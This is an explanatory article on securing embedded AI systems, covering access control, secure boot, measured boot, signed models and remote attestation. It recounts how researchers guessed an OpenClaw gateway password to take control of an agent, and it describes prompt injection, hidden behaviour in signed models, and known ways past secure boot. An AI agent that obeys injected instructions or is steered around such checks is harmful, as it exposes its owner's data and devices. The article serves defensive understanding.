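# Security boundaries around embedded AI: integrity checks, access control and privilege escalation

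## What an embedded AI system exposes and what a security boundary does

An embedded AI system is an AI model, or an agent built on one, together with the device or server that runs it and the interfaces people and programs use to reach it. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending a message or running a command. Laptops, phones, cameras, vehicles and robots host such systems. Running the model on the device keeps private data local, shortens delays and reduces exposure to network attacks (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). But it also puts the model, and whatever the model controls, within reach of anyone who can connect to the device.

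A security boundary is a point in a system that nothing should pass without a check. The system may check a file about to run, a stranger's request to connect, or a command from someone already connected. These boundaries exist to stop people who have no right to use the system and who may bring their own AI tools.

### A laptop assistant and a camera

A personal assistant agent on a laptop reads its owner's mail and calendar, sends messages and runs commands. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular among developers in early 2026, and Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how it works. A program called the gateway accepts connections to the agent and passes on those it permits. Other devices, such as a phone or second computer, register with the gateway as "nodes" and offer it capabilities such as access to the camera, the contact list and system commands. Every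 connection requires a token (a long random string) or a password. By default the gateway listens only on localhost, the address a computer uses for connections from itself. This default assumes that local connections are trustworthy, which is not always true because a web page open in the owner's browser can also make one.

The camera is a simpler machine that runs a recognition model on its own chip, perhaps to count passengers or spot pedestrians. The maker trained the model elsewhere, compressed it to fit and installed it. The camera is harder to secure because it may have no screen for asking its owner anything, and it often hangs where strangers can touch it. A robot is much the same system with motors, so a wrong output causes physical movement.

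Both systems have more ways in than their owners usually count.

| Interface | Laptop assistant | Camera or robot | What an unauthorised connection gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network port | The gateway's port | Video stream, control page | Use of the system with the rights of whomever the intruder passes for |
| Radio pairing | A phone joining as a node | Set-up from the owner's phone, a robot's remote control | A lasting place among the trusted devices |
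| Debug port | Seldom reachable on a closed laptop | Contacts on the circuit board for factory testing | Direct access to memory: the model, the keys, the software |
| Update channel | New versions of the agent and its plug-ins | Firmware and model files | Software of the intruder's choosing, which survives a restart |
| Tool connection | Mail, files, command line | Cloud account, alarm, motor controller | Data and actions beyond the device |
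| Data the model reads | Messages, documents, web pages | Whatever is in front of the sensors | Influence over the model's output, without any login |

Researchers at Oasis Security, a company that sells access management for AI agents, demonstrated the laptop case. From an unrelated website, they guessed the password to an OpenClaw gateway, gained an administrator's session and exchanged messages with the agent. Such a session also gives access to the configuration, the logs and the list of connected devices. They say an intruder could then have the agent search the owner's work chat for credentials, copy files from connected devices and run commands on them. They equate this with full compromise of the workstation. OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix within a day.

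The evidence for cameras is more general. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works on models that run on devices. One earlier survey they discuss, by Huckelberry and colleagues, covers attacks on very small chips, including attacks on the hardware (extracting memory, inducing faults, and reading secrets from side effects such as power draw), on communications and model updates, and on the model itself. Huckelberry and colleagues found that the smallest chips can run secure boot, a start-up process that refuses software without a valid signature, but lack the computing power for TLS, the standard encryption for network connections. A cheap camera may therefore have to run without TLS, which every laptop has.

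Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row covers attacks in which the intruder does not need to connect to anything. The intruder can hold a printed pattern up to the lens, or send the owner a message containing text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). Defences against these attacks are scarce. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers they surveyed covered adversarial attacks, which use inputs built to make a model err, but they found none on defending against them.

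AI applications increasingly connect to tools through one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from 2024. AAIF's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes it as a way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. A program called an MCP server offers the application "tools" it can invoke, "resources" it can read and ready-made prompts. The two exchange messages in a fixed format. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, each call carries its complete context, whereas earlier versions relied on a continuing session (PPC Land, *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, 2026). Requests over the web must also name the method they call in a header, so that a gateway can route and limit them without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026, the project's own announcement).

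### Three questions

A check at any of these interfaces can establish whether the system is unaltered, who is connecting, or what that party may do. People often confuse the three, partly because the terms overlap. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "authentication" as both verifying the identity of a user, process or device and gaining assurance that data are intact. Its entry for "authorization" lists "access control" as a synonym and also includes a manager's formal decision to put a system into service. The terms are more useful in their narrower senses, where authentication establishes who or what is connecting and authorization determines what an identified party may do.

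Checking that a system is unaltered mostly means comparing files, and most of this checking relies on two cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, changing one bit produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A matching hash does not show where the file came from, though, because an intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match.

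To sign a file digitally, its maker combines the file's hash with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the corresponding public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature is not evidence that the file is free of faults or that it is the newest version.

The OpenClaw case shows that integrity, authentication and authorization are separate questions. The researchers attacked an ordinary copy of the gateway, running as its documentation describes, so comparing hashes would have found nothing wrong. Authentication failed because the gateway treated anyone who guessed correctly as the owner. Authorization made the failure much worse, because the session came with administrator's rights. Conversely, a camera can run a tampered model even when its login page blocks every unauthorized user.

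### The reference monitor

The standard account of how to enforce limits on what users may do comes from a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The report considers the threat of a user with a legitimate account who tries to take over a shared computer. A barrier around the machine doesn't stop someone who is already inside it, including an outsider who has guessed a password. The report therefore proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that program's user may do.

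The list can take the form of a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or program that acts), each column an object (something acted upon), and each cell holds privileges, meaning rights to do a particular thing to a particular object, such as read, write or execute. If *M*[*s*, *o*] is the set of privileges in the cell for subject *s* and object *o*, the monitor permits *s* to do *p* to *o* only when *p* is a member of *M*[*s*, *o*]. For the laptop assistant a cautious owner might settle on this:

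| | Mail | Gateway settings | System commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, write | read, write | execute |
| Agent | read | none | execute, from a short list |
| Paired phone | read | none | none |
| Anyone else | none | none | none |

Privilege escalation, in these terms, is gaining a right that is not in one's row. The column for gateway settings deserves the most care, because whoever can write the settings can rewrite the matrix. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether he has access to it, whether he may change the list of who has access, whether he may change who may change that list, and so on.

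Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not run on every access. The operating system as a whole did not meet the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse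 completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Anderson thought every other commercial system of the day was open to similar criticism.

Present-day agents do poorly on the same test. If the laptop's gateway carries out every tool call the model produces, and the only safeguard is an instruction to the model to leave certain files alone, then the model is the reference monitor. It has perhaps billions of parameters, nobody can analyse it completely, and text from strangers can change its behaviour. A small, separate program that checks each call after the model has chosen it would better meet Anderson's requirements.

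His concept explicitly assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that someone protects the equipment physically, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. For a camera on a lamp post, physical protection may be the weakest of these assumptions.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who admits visitors only if something they possess matches something he knows. Because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, two of which recur throughout the later literature on access control.

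Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. It is Anderson's second requirement, and Saltzer and Schroeder spelled out what it involves. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. On a camera, it therefore applies to the debug port and the update channel, which designers easily think of as belonging to the factory. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be wary of saving time by having the system remember the result of an earlier check, because it must then update that result whenever someone's rights change.

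Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. A camera that only counts passengers, for example, does not need permission to open the building's doors. The principle does not keep intruders out, but it limits what they can do once inside and shortens the list of programs that an investigator must examine afterwards.

A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. A faulty rule then tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains. If the system instead grants access unless a rule forbids it, a faulty rule lets in someone it should have refused, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

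*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows that agents make both of the main principles harder to apply. Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires, but an agent gets a goal and picks its own route, and different routes need different rights. Complete mediation is harder when one action sets off effects in other tools, agents and outside services. In the paper's example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records. Permission to read the records does not entitle it to send them to an outside service for processing, share the draft with a reviewing agent, or deliver the result to a recipient. Each of these actions crosses a separate boundary and needs its own decision. A tool's presence on the agent's list also does not settle whether the agent may use it in a given case, which matters for MCP, where connecting a server adds tools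 to the list.

### What the checks rest on

The trusted computing base consists of all the parts that must work for the security policy to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry describes it as the totality of a system's protection mechanisms, "including hardware, firmware, and software". Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its components. On the laptop, the TCB includes the processor, the firmware, the operating system and the gateway, as well as the model if nothing else checks its tool calls. "Trusted" means that the owner depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

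Each part can check the next, so the firmware can check the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can check the gateway. Nothing checks the first part, which is called the root of trust. One of the definitions under NIST's *roots of trust* calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". According to AKIT's *root of trust* entry in an Estonian security glossary, the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 describes it as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect it when it does not. Designers often put the root of trust in a separate chip, which keeps cryptographic keys away from the ordinary software that intruders usually attack. Laptops commonly use a Trusted Platform Module for this, and Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* lists other designs for smaller devices.

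### Blocking and delaying

Some defences block a method of attack, and others only slow it down. If a gateway has no command for reading the owner's keys, an attacker can't get them through the gateway, however many times they try. A password only delays an attacker, because each guess has some chance of being right.

Security engineers measure delay by the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated it for a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, and a computer making a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. The Oasis Security researchers managed hundreds of guesses a second from a web page because the gateway didn't limit local attempts. At 300 guesses a second, finding the four-letter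 password would take 25 minutes at most. Trying every possible value of a random 128-bit token would take around 10²⁵ years at a million guesses a second, long enough to effectively block the attack.

This calculation does not suit blocks. When a systematic attack cannot succeed, the intruder has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming mistake, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very hard to estimate how long that would take. The stronger kind of defence is therefore also the one whose failure is harder to predict. It may last for the life of the device or fail as soon as someone finds a mistake, and an intruder with software that automates the search can find one faster than someone reading the code by hand.

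## Checking software and model files before they run

Secure boot is meant to block any intruder who lacks the maker's private key. The known ways past it are obtaining a key, reusing an old program with a valid signature, and disturbing the chip during the check.

### From the hardware key to the model file

Each stage of start-up checks the next before handing over control. Most laptops follow UEFI, an industry standard for firmware. On a laptop that runs Linux, the stages are:

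1. The hardware checks the firmware. In Intel's design, Boot Guard, the laptop's maker burns a hash into fuses in the hardware, and this hash determines which signing keys the hardware accepts.
2. The firmware checks the first bootloader (a program that loads the operating system) against two lists. One, called db, holds the certificates and hashes to accept, and the other, dbx, holds those to refuse. The bootloader must match db and must not match dbx.
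3. The first bootloader on Linux is a small program called a shim, which Microsoft signs. It contains a certificate from the Linux distributor and uses it to check the second bootloader, usually a program called GRUB 2.
4. GRUB 2 checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.
5. The kernel starts other programs, including the AI application, which loads the model file.

If the bootloader fails the check in step 2, the firmware reports a security violation and does not run it, according to a July 2026 account by the security company ESET. This is known as failing closed. The owner of a laptop can then repair it from a recovery disk, but a camera on a lamp post stops working until someone visits, unless its maker stored a second approved copy of the bootloader on it.

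A hierarchy of keys controls the two lists, according to Microsoft (2025). The Platform Key is at the top and normally belongs to the hardware maker. Anyone who holds one of the Key Enrollment Keys, which are below it, can change either list. Most makers put Microsoft's certificates in db, so a bootloader signed by Microsoft runs on most PCs.

UEFI's checks end with the operating system. Step 5 has no check unless the device's maker or the application's developer adds one, so a laptop can pass secure boot and then load a model file that an intruder has replaced.

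Cameras and robots often use chips with their own version of secure boot. Popov (2025) notes in *Embedded AI Security* that some of these chips have keys fused in during manufacture, which nobody can replace without physical access. He recommends that makers plan for the loss of a key by including a list of revoked keys or a second chain of checks.

### Measured boot

Measured boot records each component without necessarily stopping it. Before a component starts, the one ahead of it computes its hash and sends that to a register in a protected chip, such as the laptop's Trusted Platform Module. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only update the register by this rule:

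new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register resets to zero only when the machine restarts.

As a toy hash, let H be the remainder after division by 97, written as two digits, and suppose that the bootloader, kernel and model file have the hashes 25, 61 and 38. The register starts at 00. The first update joins 00 and 25 to make 0025, which leaves a remainder of 25. The second joins 25 and 61 to make 2561, which leaves 39. The third joins 39 and 38 to make 3938, which leaves 58.

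| What the machine loads | After one component | After two | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (25), kernel (61), model (38) | 25 | 39 | 58 |
| The same, with an altered kernel (70) | 25 | 48 | 85 |
| The approved files, but the model before the kernel | 25 | 16 | 12 |

Changing one component or swapping two of them changes the final value. An intruder with the altered kernel could easily defeat the toy hash by adding a model file whose hash is 11, which would bring the register back to 58, but SHA-256 makes this impractical.

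The bootloader measures the kernel before running it, so an altered kernel cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded. Once running, it can supply false hashes for whatever it loads, but it cannot remove its own hash from the record. The final value does not show which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes. Anyone can check the log by repeating the updates and comparing the result with the final value.

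The altered kernel still runs, however, so the record protects the owner only if a later step depends on it. For example, the chip can release the key to an encrypted disk only if the register holds the expected value, or the device can send the value to another party that decides whether to trust the device.

### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the file it covers. An intruder can therefore replace the current bootloader with an older signed version and exploit a flaw that the maker has since fixed.

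Rollback protection stops a device from running outdated versions of a program that still have valid signatures. The device runs version *v* only if its signature is valid and *v* ≥ *v*ₘᵢₙ, the minimum allowed version. Each security fix raises *v*ₘᵢₙ, and the device must store this value where an intruder cannot lower it.

UEFI first used a cruder method, adding the hash of each vulnerable file to the dbx list, which soon ran short of space. Red Hat's bootloader team, quoted by ESET, calculated that the response to BootHole, a single flaw in GRUB 2, added three certificates and 150 hashes. These took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that machines typically have for the list.

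Linux and Windows bootloaders now use version numbers as well. In the Linux scheme, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), each program carries a generation number protected by its signature. The shim refuses any program whose number is below the current minimum, and it applies the same test to itself. Shims older than version 15.3 do not contain this check, so an intruder who can swap in one that the firmware still accepts can remove the rollback protection.

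### Signed and encrypted models

A maker can sign a model file in the same way as a program. Thistle's *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices* describes a commercial system in which the maker signs the file's SHA-256 hash and the time of signing with a private key that stays in a cloud key service. The device holds the public key and checks the signature each time the application starts. If the check fails, the application must refuse to load the model, because logging a warning does not stop the model from running.

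Models need rollback protection too, because an old version may have a weakness that its maker has since fixed. The signing time helps a device tell old models from new ones, but the device must also store the latest signing time it has accepted and reject any model signed earlier.

To keep a model secret, the maker encrypts it with a key tied to one device, because signing does not hide its contents. Trusted Computing Group's *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (2025) describes a product that stores the AI application encrypted and locked to the device. A trusted program in a protected area of the processor verifies the application, decrypts it and loads it into memory. Someone who copies the flash storage cannot use the file on another machine.

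Researchers have paid a lot of attention to keeping models secret. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defences in their review dealt with theft of intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attack papers did. For the owner of a robot, a substituted model is a more direct danger than a stolen one, and encryption alone may not prevent substitution.

### Hashing a large model

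Checking a 100 GB model by computing its SHA-256 hash on a CPU can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). The paper also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, which works out to only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The actual time depends on the processor and the hash function. An operator who has to wait minutes at each start has a reason to check less often or to reuse an old result that may no longer be true.

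An ordinary SHA-256 computation is hard to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, removes most of this dependence. The maker splits the file into blocks, hashes each separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For four blocks with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)). The maker signs the root, which changes if any block changes.

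A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, can hash thousands of blocks at once. The tree also reduces the hashing needed for an update. Splitting a 100 GB file into blocks of 8,192 bytes gives about 12 million block hashes with 24 levels above them, so a maker who changes one block has to recompute 25 hashes. If an intruder may have changed any part of the file, the device still has to hash every block.

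In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) compared their GPU software with Sigstore, a widely used signing system, running on a CPU. The largest GPT-2 language model they tested, GPT2-XL, has about 1.6 billion parameters and took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The fastest of their tree designs was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU in most settings.

The high figure comes from GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. The gain was smaller with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions. Across all of Spoczynski and Melara's designs and models, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 30 times. They say that GPU checking reduces the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but their GPU had 48 GB of memory, so a model that size would not have fit. They propose loading such a model in pieces, hashing each piece and combining the results in a tree.

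Where the check happens matters as well as how long it takes. If the CPU checks the file and then sends it to the GPU, an intruder with access to the memory or the connection can alter it on the way. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Gan and Ghodsi narrow it by hashing the copy already in GPU memory, which is the copy that will run. This does not detect changes made while the model is running.

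### Test keys and stolen keys

In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly found that some computers had a Platform Key named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, had created the key for testing. Binarly's *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine Secure Boot on UEFI ecosystem* reports that hundreds of products used such a key, probably because AMI included it in its sample firmware and expected makers to replace it.

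The private half of one of these keys leaked in 2023. Anyone who had it could change the lists of accepted and refused software on every machine with that Platform Key, and so make their own software pass secure boot. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, say that the problem, which Binarly named PKfail, affected around 10% of firmware. The number of affected devices rose until Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024, then fell sharply. By May 2025 Binarly had found none among devices released that year. Owners can install new firmware from the maker. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, says they can instead replace the test key with a tool from Microsoft and its partners.

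Keys lower in the chain are harder to replace. In 2023 criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published four private Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 MSI devices. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani found two more private keys in a firmware package for Clevo laptops, and 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices relied on them. The hardware accepts these keys because of the hash in its fuses. The fuses are hard to change, which protects the root of trust from intruders but also makes it hard for makers to repair.

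Device makers choose how many keys to use. Acer had only six Platform Keys across the firmware Binarly scanned, while Lenovo had many more. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but losing one means updating more devices.

### Signed bootloaders with known flaws

BlackLotus, which researchers at ESET described in 2023, is a bootkit, a malicious program that takes control during start-up, before the operating system's defences are running. It used an old version of a Windows bootloader rather than a stolen key. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in that bootloader in January 2022 but had not added the old files to dbx, so fully updated Windows 11 machines still accepted them.

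Revocation was slow because it can stop legitimate machines from starting. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* explains that fixing a related flaw requires revoking boot managers, which could cause problems for some configurations. Microsoft included the protections in its July 2024 updates but left them off by default.

The same weakness returned on a wider scale in 2026, when ESET found 11 old shims, at version 0.9 or below, that Microsoft had signed for Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and other products. Any of them could let unsigned code run during start-up on a machine that accepts Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software. An intruder could bring a copy of the shim, so the machine was vulnerable even if its owner had never installed the affected product.

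Some of the shims accepted old versions of GRUB 2 with published flaws. The shims also had a flaw in how they checked signed files. A signed file records the length of its signature in two places. The shim used one length when checking whether the certificate had been revoked and the other when verifying the signature, so a file with mismatched lengths could pass both checks even though its certificate had been revoked. The shim project had fixed this about ten years earlier, but the old signed copies remained valid.

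An intruder must already be able to change the start-up files, so this kind of attack usually follows another one. It can then remove most of the remaining defences. Matrosov and Pagani demonstrated this on Windows 11, using a different way around secure boot. Starting from an administrator's session, they installed a bootkit that altered the kernel so that any user could load any driver.

ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. A machine with the new dbx installed blocks all 11. Machines that never start third-party software can also omit the certificate, as one class of Windows 11 PCs does by default. ESET cannot say how many similar shims remain, because nobody kept a public record of those signed before 2017.

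Copies of the list can also differ. In an earlier case, Matrosov and Pagani found that the dbx published by the UEFI Forum, the body responsible for the standard, lacked some hashes in Microsoft's version. Manufacturers that used the Forum's copy left their devices open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

### Faults in the hardware

In a fault injection attack, an attacker causes a processor to make an error while it is checking software. A brief drop in voltage, an irregular clock signal or a pulse of electromagnetic energy can make the processor skip an instruction or read a wrong value. If that happens as the start-up code decides whether a signature is valid, the device may run software that it should have refused. The survey by Huckelberry and colleagues includes fault injection among the hardware attacks it covers.

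The intruder needs physical access and often many attempts. Designers can add circuits that steady the voltage, or have the code repeat the check so that one error is not enough to bypass it. These measures delay the attack but don't rule it out. A successful attack on one camera also endangers any others that share its secret key.

### The 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011 and, according to Microsoft, expire in 2026. The key that signs changes to db and dbx expires on 24 June, the certificate for third-party bootloaders on 27 June, and the certificate for Windows' own bootloader on 19 October. The replacements date from 2023.

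Computers kept working after the old Secure Boot certificates expired in June, because the firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said that machines without the new certificates would start and operate normally. As ESET points out, expiry therefore did not remove the old shims, which can only be done by revoking them.

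A machine without the new certificates loses protection gradually, because it cannot receive new entries in dbx or fixes to the Windows bootloader. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state". If someone finds a twelfth vulnerable shim, that machine will keep accepting it.

Most supported PCs get the new Secure Boot certificates through Windows Update, though some also need new firmware. Kundu reports in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that Dell is leaving out devices whose service life ended before 2026, and that HP computers from 2018 or earlier cannot take the update. Organisations that run servers and small connected devices have to plan the change themselves, so an AI system on an industrial computer is easier to overlook than one on a laptop.

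Debian, a Linux distribution, has prepared shims signed under both the old and new certificates. Microsoft can no longer sign under the old one, so the next shim will have only the new signature. A machine that has only the old certificate will not run it, and its owner will have to keep using an older version or turn secure boot off.

### Flaws in approved code

All these checks compare a file with something that a maker approved, so they cannot detect a mistake that was already in the file at approval. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani reported a start-up program, signed under Microsoft's third-party certificate, that read a stored setting without checking it and used it to decide where to write in memory. An intruder who changed the setting could get around secure boot without altering the signed program.

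Signed software can include features that weaken security. Gigabyte signed a firmware tool whose options let users bypass secure boot. After ESET reported it, Gigabyte said it would remove the tool from its update packages, according to Sarvepalli (2026). A signed model can likewise contain hidden behaviour from its training, which a hash check won't detect because the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

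The checking code can also be flawed. AMD's processors verify signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that determine how the processor carries out other instructions. Google's security team found that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication, which let the team forge updates that the processors accepted. An intruder needs high privileges on the machine to exploit this flaw, but would then control the processor that runs every later check.

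## Proving a system's state to another party

Measured boot leaves a record inside the machine, but the party that needs to check it is often elsewhere. A camera's maker may want to know what the camera has loaded before sending it the key to an encrypted model, and someone renting a server may want to know that it runs the approved AI software before sending it private mail. They can't rely on a reply from the machine's ordinary software, because altered software can send the same reply as the approved version. In remote attestation, a protected part of the machine signs the record, and the rest of the machine cannot change it.

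### One exchange

The standard terms come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Its *RFC 9334* describes an architecture called RATS, which has three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

Suppose a camera holds an encrypted model and needs the key. The maker runs both the verifier and a key server, which is the relying party.

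1. The camera asks for the key. The verifier replies with a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The camera's protected chip joins the nonce *n* to the measurement *m* in its register and signs both with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's maker. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that *m* is one of its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.
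4. The verifier passes its result to the key server, which sends the key or refuses.

The verifier accepts only when the signature on *n* ‖ *m* is valid, *n* is the nonce it has just sent, and *m* is in *R*, the set of reference values. With the toy hash used earlier for measured boot, the approved camera's register holds 58 and the one with the altered kernel holds 85. If *R* = {58}, the altered camera gets no key, so it can still run its altered software, but without the model.

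In May 2026, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and two companies published a draft design for such checks, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). The design also requires evidence that the firmware is no older than a set minimum and that nobody has enabled the debug interfaces since start-up. Spina, Warner and colleagues recommend that the key server withdraw its keys if a machine later fails a check, and that the operator rebuild the machine instead of repairing it in place.

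The relying party can create the nonce instead of the verifier. In a draft on keeping evidence fresh, IETF (2026) describes one arrangement in which the relying party sends the nonce it created to the verifier. In another, the verifier copies the nonce from the evidence into its result, and the relying party checks it. Either works as long as someone compares the nonce in the evidence with the one sent.

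A client can use attestation to check the AI system before sending it a prompt, and the AI system can use it to check a device that tries to connect. The RFC gives the example of a bank's system that refuses to do business with another system unless that system is known to be in a good state. The laptop assistant's gateway could likewise check a phone that tries to join as a node and refuse it if its operating system has been altered, even if it supplies the right password. But a stolen phone with unaltered software would pass, because the evidence describes the device and not the person holding it.

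### Replay and relay

Without a nonce, an intruder could record the camera's answer while the camera was running approved software, alter the camera, and send the old answer whenever the verifier asked. The nonce prevents this replay attack because the old signature covers an earlier number, not the one the verifier just sent.

The nonce has to be long and unpredictable. If an intruder has collected answers to 1,000 different 16-bit nonces, there is about a 1.5% chance (1,000 in 65,536) that the next challenge matches one of them. With 128-bit nonces, even a million stored answers give a chance of about 3 in 10³³. Length doesn't help if the intruder can predict a nonce, because they can have the camera sign the answer before they alter it.

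A nonce doesn't stop a relay attack, in which an impostor sets up a server that poses as the AI service. When a client sends a challenge, the impostor forwards it to a genuine machine and returns that machine's answer. The signature is valid, the nonce is new and the measurement matches, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the impostor, who can read everything the client sends. An ordinary TLS certificate doesn't prevent this, because it establishes the server's name but not what kind of machine is at the other end of the connection.

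The fix is to bind the evidence to the connection. The genuine machine creates its TLS key pair inside the protected area and includes a hash of the public key in what it signs, so the signature covers *n* ‖ *m* ‖ H(TLS public key). The client compares that hash with the key its own connection is using. An impostor that uses a different key fails this comparison, and one that presents the genuine machine's public key cannot complete the connection without the private key. The protection therefore depends on how securely that private key is stored, and Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose how they store it.

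The timing of the evidence also affects security. Some designs send it during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Spina and colleagues cite a formal analysis by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which found that some of these designs are open to relay attacks and that sending the evidence after the handshake is secure against them.

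This only works if the encrypted connection runs all the way to the protected machine. Many services put a program in front of their servers that ends the client's connection, reads the request and opens a second connection to one of the servers. The client then sees the front program's key, so the hashes cannot match. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. A gateway that routes MCP requests by their headers has this problem, because it must decrypt the traffic to read the headers. Operators can switch to a simpler program that passes encrypted traffic on unread, or set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind the evidence to that one.

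Shortcuts in TLS can make replay possible again. A client can resume an earlier session without a full handshake, and then relies on evidence from that session. It can also send data before the handshake finishes, and someone who captures this early data can resend it, sometimes to a different server in the same group. Spina and colleagues tell operators to refuse early data and suggest limiting how long a client can resume a session.

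### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory. On a rented server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read it too. An intruder who takes over either one gets the model and whatever users have sent it, even if the AI software has no flaw.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes this access away from them. On servers, it usually protects a whole virtual machine, as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each protected virtual machine has its own temporary key. A circuit in the processor uses this key to encrypt what the virtual machine writes to its private memory and to decrypt it when the virtual machine reads it. The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine, but can read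 its private memory only in encrypted form.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE can also sign evidence that it ran the code the customer wanted. This lets a client check a server that belongs to somebody else. But a TEE does not correct mistakes in the software inside it. If a flaw in the AI application lets a stranger run commands, those commands run inside the protected area too.

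### Attesting a CPU and a GPU together

The GPU that runs a large model is outside the CPU's protected area, and the connection between them passes through parts of the machine that an intruder may control. NVIDIA first added a mode for this situation in its H100 generation of GPUs, and Gu and colleagues studied how it works.

In this mode the GPU blocks direct access to most of its memory. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys, and each encrypts its data before placing it in a shared area of ordinary memory for the other to read. While it is working, the H100 protects its own memory with access controls rather than encryption, because NVIDIA considers it highly impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the connections inside.

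A client needs evidence about both processors.

| | CPU report | GPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The CPU, with a key certified by Intel or AMD | The GPU, with a key certified through a chain that ends at NVIDIA |
| What it contains | Measurements of the virtual machine at launch, the firmware version, whether debugging is off | 64 measurement records for firmware and settings, plus data that identify the driver and firmware versions |
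| Where the reference values come from | The chip maker and cloud provider for the platform, the customer for the virtual machine | NVIDIA's online service |

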